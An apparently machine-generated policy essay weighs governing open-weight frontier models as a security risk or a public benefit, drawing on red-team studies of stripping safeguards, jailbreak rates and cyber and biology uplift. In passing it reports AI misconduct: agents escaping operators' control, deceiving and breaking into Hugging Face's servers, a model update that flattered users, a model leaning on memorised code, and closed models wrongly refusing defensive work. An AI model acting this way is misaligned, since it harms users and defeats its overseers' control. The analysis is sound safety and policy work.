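# Should open-weight frontier AI be governed as a security risk or as a public benefit?

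## What are open weights, and what do the two framings ask?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download them. A closed model stays on servers its developer controls, and users reach it only through a service such as a chat application. The distinction has become a policy dispute because some developers now publish the weights of frontier models, which are models at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Governments and companies disagree about how to judge such a release. Some start from the serious harm that hostile or careless users could do with the model. Others start from what users and society gain: lower prices, choice, privacy, research and less concentrated power.

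Most of the capable open-weight models of late 2026 are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, and adds that open-weight models generally trail the best closed American ones, though the gap is narrowing. OpenAI (gpt-oss), Google (Gemma 4) and the French company Mistral also publish weights.

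### What a holder of the weights can do

A language model predicts the next piece of text by converting the user's text into numbers and combining them, layer after layer, with other numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* explains that a model the size of Meta's Llama 4 has hundreds of billions of weights, in a file that can be several hundred gigabytes. Anyone with that file and the means to run it has the finished model without paying to train it, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models.

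The simplest thing a holder can do with the file is run it, either on its own machines, so that no data leaves its premises, or on rented ones. Some open-weight models fit on a personal device, but the largest need specialised hardware. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and GLM's developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) infer that mainly well-resourced actors could misuse the largest open-weight models. That seems right for people who must serve or retrain the model themselves, but it is less reassuring once somebody else has retrained it and shared the result.

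Anyone who has the weights can also inspect the model, e.g. by recording its internal activity while it computes. Some safety research needs this access, which the usual commercial interfaces do not offer. But the weights do not come with a list of what the model learned from, and without the training data nobody outside the developer can trace a bias to its source or settle a copyright question.

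The holder's ability to retrain the model matters most to the dispute. Fine-tuning continues the training on a small set of chosen examples, which shifts the weights towards the behaviour in those examples. With efficient methods, this can take hours on a single high-end chip. The same procedure can teach a model a minority language or train it to stop refusing harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that users have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Separate filters that block harmful inputs or outputs are even easier to remove, because the holder can run the model without them. The holder can also pass the file on, altered or not.

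These powers resemble the four freedoms in the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI: to use, study, modify and share (quoted in Foster, 2025, *Openness in AI and downstream governance*). Most open-weight models do not meet this definition, because their developers withhold the training data and code or attach conditions to the licence. Critics use the term "open washing" for describing such models as open.

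### How much control the developer keeps

There are several arrangements between a secret model and a fully open one. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts them into six levels, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, has a similar list of seven. The range below merges the two lists. An API is a connection that lets other software send requests to a model.

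| Level of access | What an outsider can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed, e.g. Google's Flamingo | Nothing | Everything |
| Hosted service, e.g. Midjourney | Send inputs and read outputs | Log use, change filters, replace the model, close accounts |
| API, e.g. Claude 4 | Build the model into other software | All of that, and cap the rate of requests |
| Fine-tuning through an API, e.g. GPT-5 | Adapt the model without holding its weights | All of that, and screen the training examples |
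| Gated download, e.g. Meta's first LLaMA | Run and alter the weights after approval | Choose the first recipients, with little hold on onward copies |
| Open weights, e.g. DeepSeek R1 | Run, inspect, retrain and pass on | Offer a newer version and ask websites to remove the old one |
| Fully open, e.g. AI2's OLMo | All of that, and study the training data and code | The same as for open weights |

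Staged release, which Solaiman lists as a level of its own, is better understood as movement down this table over time. OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, and studied possible harms between the steps. This approach depends on the weights staying private until their planned release. When Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared. Gated downloads have the same weakness, since an approved recipient can send the file to anybody.

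*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. That is fair for many purposes, and a developer can choose the documentation, licence and timing of a release. But control does not shrink evenly from one row to the next. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the break at the point where the weights become public, after which the developer can no longer update filters, revoke access, watch usage or shut the system down. This slightly overstates the loss of control, because many customers rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that developers may be able to arrange some monitoring with those hosts. That monitoring does not cover people who run the model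 on their own computers.

A developer also does not always use the control it keeps. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer et al., 2024) points out that a closed model loses much of its intended safety advantage if monitoring is poor or nobody enforces the terms of use.

### Why publication is irreversible

Two OpenAI models show the difference. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues counted more than 3 million downloads of that model a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. If evaluators had found the same fault in it, OpenAI could only have published a corrected version and asked people to switch.

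Hugging Face or a similar site can delete a model's page, which deters casual users. But this doesn't remove copies on private disks, which their owners can upload elsewhere or trade directly. For the same reason, flaws in the model remain in every product built on it until the product's maker chooses to update.

Tse and colleagues point out that a developer who withholds a model's weights can still release them later, but a release cannot be undone. Other things being equal, a decision-maker who is unsure about a model's dangers should therefore prefer to wait. But other things are seldom equal, because research and savings lost during the wait cannot be recovered either, and the option to withhold loses its value if somebody else publishes a comparable model in the meantime.

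Users also want open weights because they can keep them permanently. AI Central reports that when Anthropic retired two Claude models from its API, every application built on them had to migrate or break. An organisation that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running the same model for as long as it likes, which also matters to scientists who need to repeat an experiment on an unchanged model.

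### The two framings

Under the security framing, officials judge a release first by the serious harm that hostile or careless users could do with the model. They start with the worst plausible users and ask what a criminal group or hostile state could do with the weights once the refusals are removed. The developer must show before publication that the risk is tolerable. Defence and intelligence agencies, export-control offices and government AI security institutes tend to lead, because they know most about the threats. They tend to use pre-release tests, licences, export controls, restricted access and delay. They most fear allowing the release of a dangerous model that nobody can recall.

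Under the public-benefit framing, policymakers first consider what users and society would gain, so they focus on the hospitals, small companies and university laboratories that would use the model. Anyone who wants to restrict publication must show that release would add harm beyond what people could already do with other tools (the marginal risk). Competition authorities, ministries of science and industry, and data-protection regulators would naturally lead, using antitrust law, research funding, public purchasing and exemptions from regulatory duties. They most fear withholding a useful model that would have done little damage. That mistake is hard to notice afterwards because lost benefits, such as a medicine that was never discovered, don't appear in incident reports.

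The burden of proof probably matters most of these differences, because the evidence is often too thin to meet it either way. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that existing research could not adequately characterise the added risk from open models for most of the types of misuse they examined. Given such a gap, someone who puts the burden on those who want to restrict release will conclude that it may go ahead, while someone who puts it on the developer will conclude that release must wait, perhaps indefinitely. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If Krueger is right, a developer cannot fully meet a strict burden, and regulators who impose one have to say how much doubt they will accept.

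People who share a framing can still disagree about the answer. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, observes that some people who put safety first favour open models because more outsiders can then find and repair flaws. Some who put innovation first doubt that open models help much, because many would-be users lack the computing power. In July 2024, Bateman and colleagues, a group of eighteen from AI companies, universities and civil society, declared the quarrel between "pro-open" and "anti-open" camps out of date. They agreed that most releases so far had done more good than harm and that a few future models might need "precautionary friction", such as staged release. This agreement was easier to reach when, in the group's view, there was no compelling evidence that any major company had published a model it clearly should not have. It also does not settle which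 models would need such friction, and the group conceded that release decisions rest on value judgments about risk.

### What the word "security" does

According to securitisation theory in international relations, treating open weights as a security issue rather than, say, industrial policy can help a government justify emergency measures. The leading statement of the theory is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) summarises its view of security as a status that people confer on an issue, not an objective condition. Somebody with standing presents the issue as a threat to the survival of something that people value, which the theory calls the referent object. By doing so, the speaker "generates endorsement of emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise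 bind", in the words of the 1998 book as quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*. The speaker may fail. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies the theory to advanced AI, stresses that legislatures, publics or other audiences have to accept the threat and tolerate the extraordinary response.

With open weights, a minister or the head of an AI company might warn that a coming model would let attackers disable hospitals and power grids. The referent object, or thing to be protected, is the country's ability to function, and the audience is the legislature, the software industry and allied governments. If they accept the warning, the government can demand that developers seek permission before publishing a model's weights. In ordinary politics, that demand would meet objections about free expression, trade and academic freedom, and officials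 would have to answer each one. When the issue is treated as a security matter, those objections carry less weight, and officials may decide on evidence they do not disclose.

The threat may still be real. The theory concerns how an issue gets its status, and a warning can be both accurate and useful to the person who gives it. But the theory does give us a reason to look at who is speaking, which rules the proposed measure would suspend, and whether anyone has set a date for restoring them.

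The label also means different things to different governments. Guo and Zhang measured which words occur close together in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025. They found "health" near "safety" in the European Union's documents and "robustness" near it in those of the United States. The Chinese documents use a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and the word closest to it was "stability". These word counts provide little evidence about enforcement, but they suggest that governments which agree on the "safety" of open weights may agree on little of substance.

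### One invented model

Suppose a mid-sized company has trained a model called Alder and must decide whether to publish its weights. Supporters of both framings agree on the facts. Alder finds exploitable flaws in old software about as well as a competent professional. Fine-tuning that costs a few thousand dollars removes its refusals. It needs a server with eight expensive chips, costs a fifth as much to run as the nearest closed service, and works well in several languages that competing developers neglect. A hospital group wants it for patient notes that are not allowed to leave the hospital's network. A foreign company expects to publish a similar model in six months.

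A security official would ask which groups could afford the server, how many hospitals and water utilities still run the old software, and whether their staff could repair it within the six months. She would also want the company to fine-tune Alder as an attacker would and test the result. An official concerned with public benefit would ask what the hospitals pay now, where their patients' data goes, whether anyone outside the company could verify its claims about Alder, and whether withholding the weights would leave buyers with a single supplier.

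The two officials could agree on every measurement and still send the company different letters, because they weigh some of the same facts in opposite ways. The need for an eight-chip server reassures the first official because it keeps out amateurs, but disappoints the second because it also keeps out small clinics. Cheap fine-tuning lets people remove the model's refusals and also lets them improve its use of neglected languages. The foreign release gives the first official a deadline for repairs, while the second has reason to doubt that delay would achieve anything except the loss of customers.

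### Where the framings overlap

Cyber defence belongs to both framings, since it gives even an official who cares only about security some reason to want open weights. When agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with advanced closed models. The models' safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attempted exploit and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports. That month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a letter that defenders need models comparable to those of the attackers. Several signatories have a commercial interest in the argument because they sell the chips and cloud services that open-weight models run on, but the Hugging Face case is a real example of the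 need they describe.

Dependence on a foreign supplier can begin as an economic benefit and become a security concern. Cheap Chinese models benefit the companies that use them, but Hedlin treats American reliance on them as a reason for the United States to develop safer open-weight models of its own. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes exempting American companies from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against threats such as Chinese theft of their models. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The proposal is hard to assign to either framing because it uses competition policy to address a security worry. Wæver himself warned in 1995 that if security were widened to one new subject after another, it would eventually cover all of politics. Dependence on foreign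 software could easily become an example of this, since hardly any country could avoid it.

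## What does the security case rest on?

The security case against publishing a capable model's weights has five premises:

1. The model gives a small group the means to do harm on a very large scale.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards.
3. Nobody can watch what the holders do, or cut off those who misuse the model.
4. The developer cannot undo the release.
5. Defenders need longer to protect people than attackers need to strike.

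If all five premises are true of a model, publishing it exposes everyone to its worst users for as long as copies exist. But removable safeguards, missing oversight and irreversibility apply to every open-weight model, including harmless ones. A small translation model, for example, stays harmless even if its refusals are removed. The argument therefore depends mostly on what a model can do and how fast defenders can respond. It also depends on an unstated premise, that attackers could not get the same help elsewhere, which its best-known critics have disputed.

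### Dario Amodei's version of the argument

In July 2026 the press reported that American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies signed a letter defending open weights, and some people accused Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, of wanting a ban to protect its business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement that the company had never advocated one. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are valuable to businesses, developers and researchers.

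He then described two "nightmare scenarios". He worries most that authoritarian governments, of which he considers China's the most capable, will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people very deeply. He thinks this danger does not depend on whether the models have open weights. The most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry.

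His secondary concern is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. On this count, he thinks open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk than closed ones, whatever country they come from. Developers can hardly apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and cannot withdraw them. Banning American businesses from using them would not help, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

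Only Amodei's second worry is an argument against open weights as such, and he qualifies it with "potentially". Readers can easily miss this when the model is Chinese, because both worries then seem to apply to the same release.

The part of the statement most relevant to the security case concerns biology. The companies' letter asserted that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers, but Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He worries that sufficiently capable models may let someone use widely available materials to quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons, while defence would take several years even in the best case. His example of the best case is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of Covid-19 vaccines.

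The claim about defence rests on experience with a real pandemic, but the claim about attack is a forecast, and the statement gives no evidence of how close any model is to that point. Amodei more or less accepts this, since he wants rigorous testing before release to answer such questions. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports the critics' charge that Anthropic is disparaging cheaper competitors, but also notes that he has warned about his own company's models. His commercial interest is a good reason to look for evidence from others.

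### What OpenAI found when it attacked its own model

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to find out what a determined attacker could do with the model. Other developers had estimated harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, which is weak evidence about a model that users can retrain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore took the attacker's role. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build a similar model from scratch. They retrained it with OpenAI's own best methods, which few real attackers could match.

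The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests. They then gave one version further training in biology, with specialist questions and a web browser. Another version practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which contestants break into deliberately flawed software to find hidden text. For comparison, the researchers used o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High". In biology, a model reaches that level when it can give novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat.

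On OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point in tacit laboratory knowledge and scored lower on everything else. It was still worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. On four outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

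The training in hacking raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. Every model scored zero on simulated computer networks unless the testers gave it hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as bad time management or giving up on a promising approach, which the extra training did not fix. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field.

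The study is probably better evidence of how gpt-oss performed in these tests than of the most it could do. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training sets were small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and that they gave the model only simple tools. Later users could improve both the data and the tools. Most of the biology tests also used harmless stand-ins for the skills that would matter.

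### How quickly the cyber result went out of date

Wallace and colleagues wrote that the best models of 2025 were still well below expert attackers and struggled to carry out complex operations from start to finish. A year later, this was no longer a safe description of open-weight models. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made the same comparison and added that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws.

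GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), published on 29 September, reports Anthropic's tests of the model. It compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders because it could build sophisticated exploits on its own.

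GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview had similar results on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). On a harder internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 completed none of them.

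Even a success rate of one in eight can be useful to an attacker searching for flaws in a copy of some software on his own machine, because he can try as often as he likes. Wallace and colleagues made this point about gpt-oss, which they estimated would have needed 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional-level ones. Well-resourced people might be able to make that many attempts in private, but the number would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

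Anthropic also had security researchers work with the models. Over the course of a day, with less than an hour of one researcher's attention, GLM-5.3 found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working exploit. Another researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws. It combined them into an exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The researchers presumably knew which targets to choose and how to judge the output, so the experiments are good evidence that the models save experts a great deal of time but weaker evidence that they would turn an amateur into an expert.

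Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so other people's results matter here:

| Who tested GLM-5.3 | What they found | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 2026 | The most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, about four months behind the American frontier | Some of the American models were available only to vetted users |
| Irregular, a security research firm, October 2026 | Completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open-weight model | GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 on a similar but not identical test |
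| Z.ai itself, August 2026 | 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | The developer gains from a high score |

Kumari reports CAISI's result, and The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports Irregular's. Japan's AI Safety Institute published a further evaluation on 30 October, which rated the model's ability to develop attack code at more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

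Anthropic's central claim about capability looks sound, because two governments found much the same thing without a rival's motive to exaggerate the danger or a developer's motive to exaggerate the skill. The scores may be somewhat inflated, though. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a separate test in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also draw on memorised code, and memorisation cannot explain how GLM-5.3 found previously unknown browser flaws. All of these tests measure what the model can do in isolated environments, so we still have to guess how often criminals would succeed with it.

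### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

The evidence on biology is thinner, and some of it goes against the security case. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, run between June and August 2025. One group could use language models and the other had only the internet. Both attempted real laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. The investigators registered their plan in advance and did not know who was in which group.

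Only 5.2% of the language-model group (about four people) completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (about five). The language-model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

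That interval is wide enough that the models could have slightly hindered novices or more than doubled their chances. The trial is fairly strong evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could not take a beginner all the way to a virus. It is not evidence about later models or about people who already have some training. The second group may matter more, since a biology graduate who wanted to do harm would start with more knowledge than the volunteers had.

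The result also casts some doubt on the written tests that OpenAI and others rely on. Models had scored close to experts on several of these tests, but access to such models made little measurable difference in the lab. High scores on written questions probably overstate how much a model helps a novice in practice.

Zhang complains that developers often leave it unclear which attacker they have in mind, and proposes that they specify six attributes beforehand: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The complaint applies to the evidence here. OpenAI imagined a millionaire with a machine-learning team, Anthropic used professional security researchers, and Hong and colleagues recruited beginners. Even if all three results are correct, they provide very little information about a competent group of five people with a modest budget and two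 years.

There are signs that the top of the range is moving. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would assist "moderately-resourced state programs" in developing weapons of mass destruction. This is much weaker than finding that it would. GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 in hacking, but that doesn't mean it also does in biology.

### Do the safeguards come off?

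People who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards cheaply. Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss so that its refusal rates on unsafe prompts fell to near zero, and the model kept its score on a general science test. Anthropic's researchers altered a copy of GLM-5.3, and its refusals fell from above 90% to about 3% and 2% on two of the three sets of harmful requests they tested. Its general scientific ability stayed about the same. Several developers published their own altered versions within days of GLM-5.3's launch, so an attacker could use one of those instead of altering the model.

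Anthropic's headline figure comes from Fasano and colleagues, who report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. The 64% came from changing how the tester presented the request, which requires no access to the weights. That result reflects weak safety training, and a closed model with equally weak training and no other filters would presumably have the same fault. The 100% came from an altered copy of the model, which only open weights make possible. The comparison with Claude fairly describes what outsiders can do to each product, although Anthropic chose the attacks.

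Whether safeguards can be removed may matter less for hacking than it seems. The original gpt-oss never refused in OpenAI's cyber tests, and o3 refused only 0.7% of the time. Irregular tested the official, unaltered version of GLM-5.3, and it refused none of the offensive tasks. A request to find a flaw looks much the same from an attacker as from a defender, so developers who want to serve security professionals leave many such requests unblocked.

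A developer could instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that there is nothing to unlock. OpenAI tried a mild form of this with gpt-oss, filtering hazardous material from the training data and roughly halving the share of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found no substantial difference in biological ability between gpt-oss and o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction. More thorough removal might work better, and Amodei mentions promising research on modular training, but the gpt-oss result suggests that small adjustments to the data achieve little.

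### What nobody can watch or take back

How much the missing oversight matters depends on how much misuse closed providers notice and stop. The Decoder reports that AI companies know from their usage data that people already attempt cyber and biological attacks with closed models. Nobody collects such data for a model that runs on someone's own computer, so a lack of recorded attacks with open-weight models is only weak evidence that there have been few.

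Because the release of open weights can't be reversed, the timing of safety tests matters more. A developer tests a model once, with the tools available at the time. The weights then stay in circulation while other people write better software around them and assemble better training data. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for additional safety testing and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. That was sensible, but the testing had to cover everything that anyone will do with the model afterwards.

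### Does defence lag behind attack?

Zhang gives the standard reason AI might favour attackers in cybersecurity, which is that an attacker needs only one working exploit while a defender has to guard every way in. AI tools are also still unreliable, and a criminal can use an unreliable tool on someone else's systems more freely than a hospital can use one on its own. Zhang also cites early polling of experts, which suggests a growing consensus that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term.

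However, software makers can repair a flaw once and send the repair to everybody, which is not possible with human bodies. Anthropic reports that trusted defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help defenders. But after a flaw is found, it takes time to install the repair on every machine. GLM-5.3-Flash built its exploit from flaws that were already public, and such attacks work on people who have not updated.

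Defenders who have no capable model are worse off still. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and writes as antirez, replied to Amodei that volunteers who maintain open-source software will miss bugs if they are outside the programmes that grant access to the best closed models. Meanwhile, he argued, people with the right interests get into those programmes or retrain open-weight models to find bugs. He thinks that restricting access creates the weapon it is meant to prevent. His argument has some force for small projects but less for the big browser and operating-system makers, which restricted programmes can reach fairly easily.

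The security case therefore has a different weakness for each of the two main dangers. In cybersecurity, there is good evidence that published models are capable, but whether they help attackers more than defenders is open to dispute. In biology, attackers very probably do have the advantage, as Amodei says, but there is little public evidence that any published model gets a person past the practical difficulties. A security official who combines the evidence of capability from cybersecurity with the attacker's advantage in biology can make the case look stronger than it is in either field.

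### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues supplied the best-known objection in 2024. They asked anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to work through six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Establish how much of that harm occurs already without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with the internet, closed models and other existing tools.
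5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the test to earlier studies of several kinds of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found that most had described a threat without establishing the baseline. In *Will Releasing the Weights of Future Large Language Models Grant Widespread Access to Pandemic Agents?*, Gopal and colleagues (2023) gave participants a version of Meta's Llama 2 with its safeguards removed and recorded how much information it gave them about obtaining the 1918 influenza virus. The study had no comparison group that used only the internet, so it had no baseline for measuring how much the model added.

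When Kapoor and colleagues applied the test themselves, they judged the added risk from open models to be low for automated discovery of software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

Their criticism no longer applies equally across fields, but it still holds in biology, where the trial by Hong and colleagues shows why it was worth making. When that trial included the internet-only group that earlier work lacked, the apparent benefit of the models shrank to something hard to distinguish from zero. But the trial compared language models with the internet, so it did not measure what open weights add beyond closed models.

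The judgment about software flaws no longer looks reliable. Anthropic's report compares GLM-5.3 with earlier models and with a closed model that most attackers cannot use, and finds that GLM-5.3 completes tasks on which GLM-5.2 failed. This is evidence that GLM-5.3 adds to what attackers can do with available AI models. But because the report compares only AI models, it doesn't establish how much GLM-5.3 adds to attackers' other options. GLM-5.3 may offer little to a criminal gang that already buys its exploits and a lot to one that cannot afford them.

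OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, by Wallace and colleagues, comes fairly close to what Kapoor and colleagues asked for. It specifies an attacker, compares the model with rivals and lists many of its own limitations. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those rivals, so they underestimated what an attacker could already get from them. gpt-oss therefore probably added even less to an attacker's capabilities than the comparison suggests.

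But the same study warns that the test can miss risk that builds up over several releases. Suppose officials agree that a model is too dangerous to publish once it can complete half of a set of attack tasks, and the best published model completes 10%. Five companies then release models that complete 18%, 26%, 34%, 42% and 50%. Each adds only eight points to what was already available, so each developer can truthfully say that its marginal risk is small, even though the last model reaches the limit. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

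An absolute limit has the opposite problem, because once one model above the limit is in circulation, withholding an equally capable one protects hardly anybody. GLM-5.3 is now part of the baseline for every later release, so a developer with a similarly capable model could pass the marginal test by pointing to it. I think officials need both the absolute limit, to decide when a class of models deserves attention, and the marginal test, to decide whether stopping a particular release would achieve anything.

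### Is a closed laboratory the more likely place for an accident?

antirez agrees with Amodei that AI may be very dangerous in the near future, and thinks that open-weight models are the mildest of its risks. He expects the first serious incident to happen inside the walls of a frontier laboratory, while staff are testing a new model or when somebody with early access makes a mistake. He points to the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation. Open models, he says, appear only after testing, and after similar capabilities have been available through an API for some time. A closed model is a few terabytes of data, and one insider with the wrong goals could leak it.

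He is probably right about accidents. The most capable models are closed, so new and unexpected behaviour will tend to appear in them first. The Straits Times notes that evaluators have documented plenty of deception by agents built on Chinese models, but no case of one escaping its operators' control on its own, as some agents at American companies have.

Open release is harder to compare with leaks. A thief may well keep a stolen model to himself, whereas a published model reaches everyone at once, including people who could never have stolen it. But the stolen model might be far more capable, and its developer might not know about the theft.

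The security case is mainly about deliberate misuse, and a high risk of accidents in San Francisco does not reduce the risk that somebody misuses a published model elsewhere. antirez does not really deny this. One of his two greatest fears, that a few individuals will cause a catastrophe with a virus, is very close to Amodei's. They disagree largely about timing. antirez wrote that open models could not yet pose such a danger, but the laboratory trial that best supports him used models a year older than the ones he was defending.

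## What does the public gain from open weights?

The technology companies Amodei answered in July 2026 had made most of the case for open weights in one letter. They note that open-source software supports most of the internet and argue that AI could spread through the economy in the same way. Start-ups, universities and public institutions could build on a capable model without training one themselves or paying top prices for every task. Competition would extend to cloud services, chips and applications, and customers would not be stuck with one supplier. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure".

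They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they oppose a ban. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. They also defend distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, but accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying of closed models.

Nvidia's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists the 25 signatories from the letter's launch on 24 July, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August and describes OpenAI as a later signer. Microsoft's later copy of the letter also lists Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic did not sign. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba did not sign either, as would be expected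 for a letter about American leadership. Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of open weights, and the letter gives no figures, so the evidence for its claims has to come from elsewhere.

### Price competition among hosts

Anyone with suitable computers can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, whereas the developer of a closed model decides who may sell access. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, compared the two on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models from many suppliers. Sixteen providers competed to sell access to the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5. Five services sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but they all charged the same price, presumably because Anthropic set it.

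Hosts of the same weights compete mainly on price and speed, so the price should fall towards the cost of computing. In summer 2025, open-weight models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens (a token is roughly a word), and closed models cost $1.86. Nagle and Yue attribute this 87% gap mainly to competition. But the closed models were somewhat better on average and may have cost more to run, which probably explains some of the gap. Among the open-weight models, having more hosts was only weakly associated with a lower price (a correlation of −0.23).

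The competition argument predates the letter. In July 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, wrote that open-weight models could drive innovation, reduce costs and give consumers more choice. This was a staff view and had no legal force.

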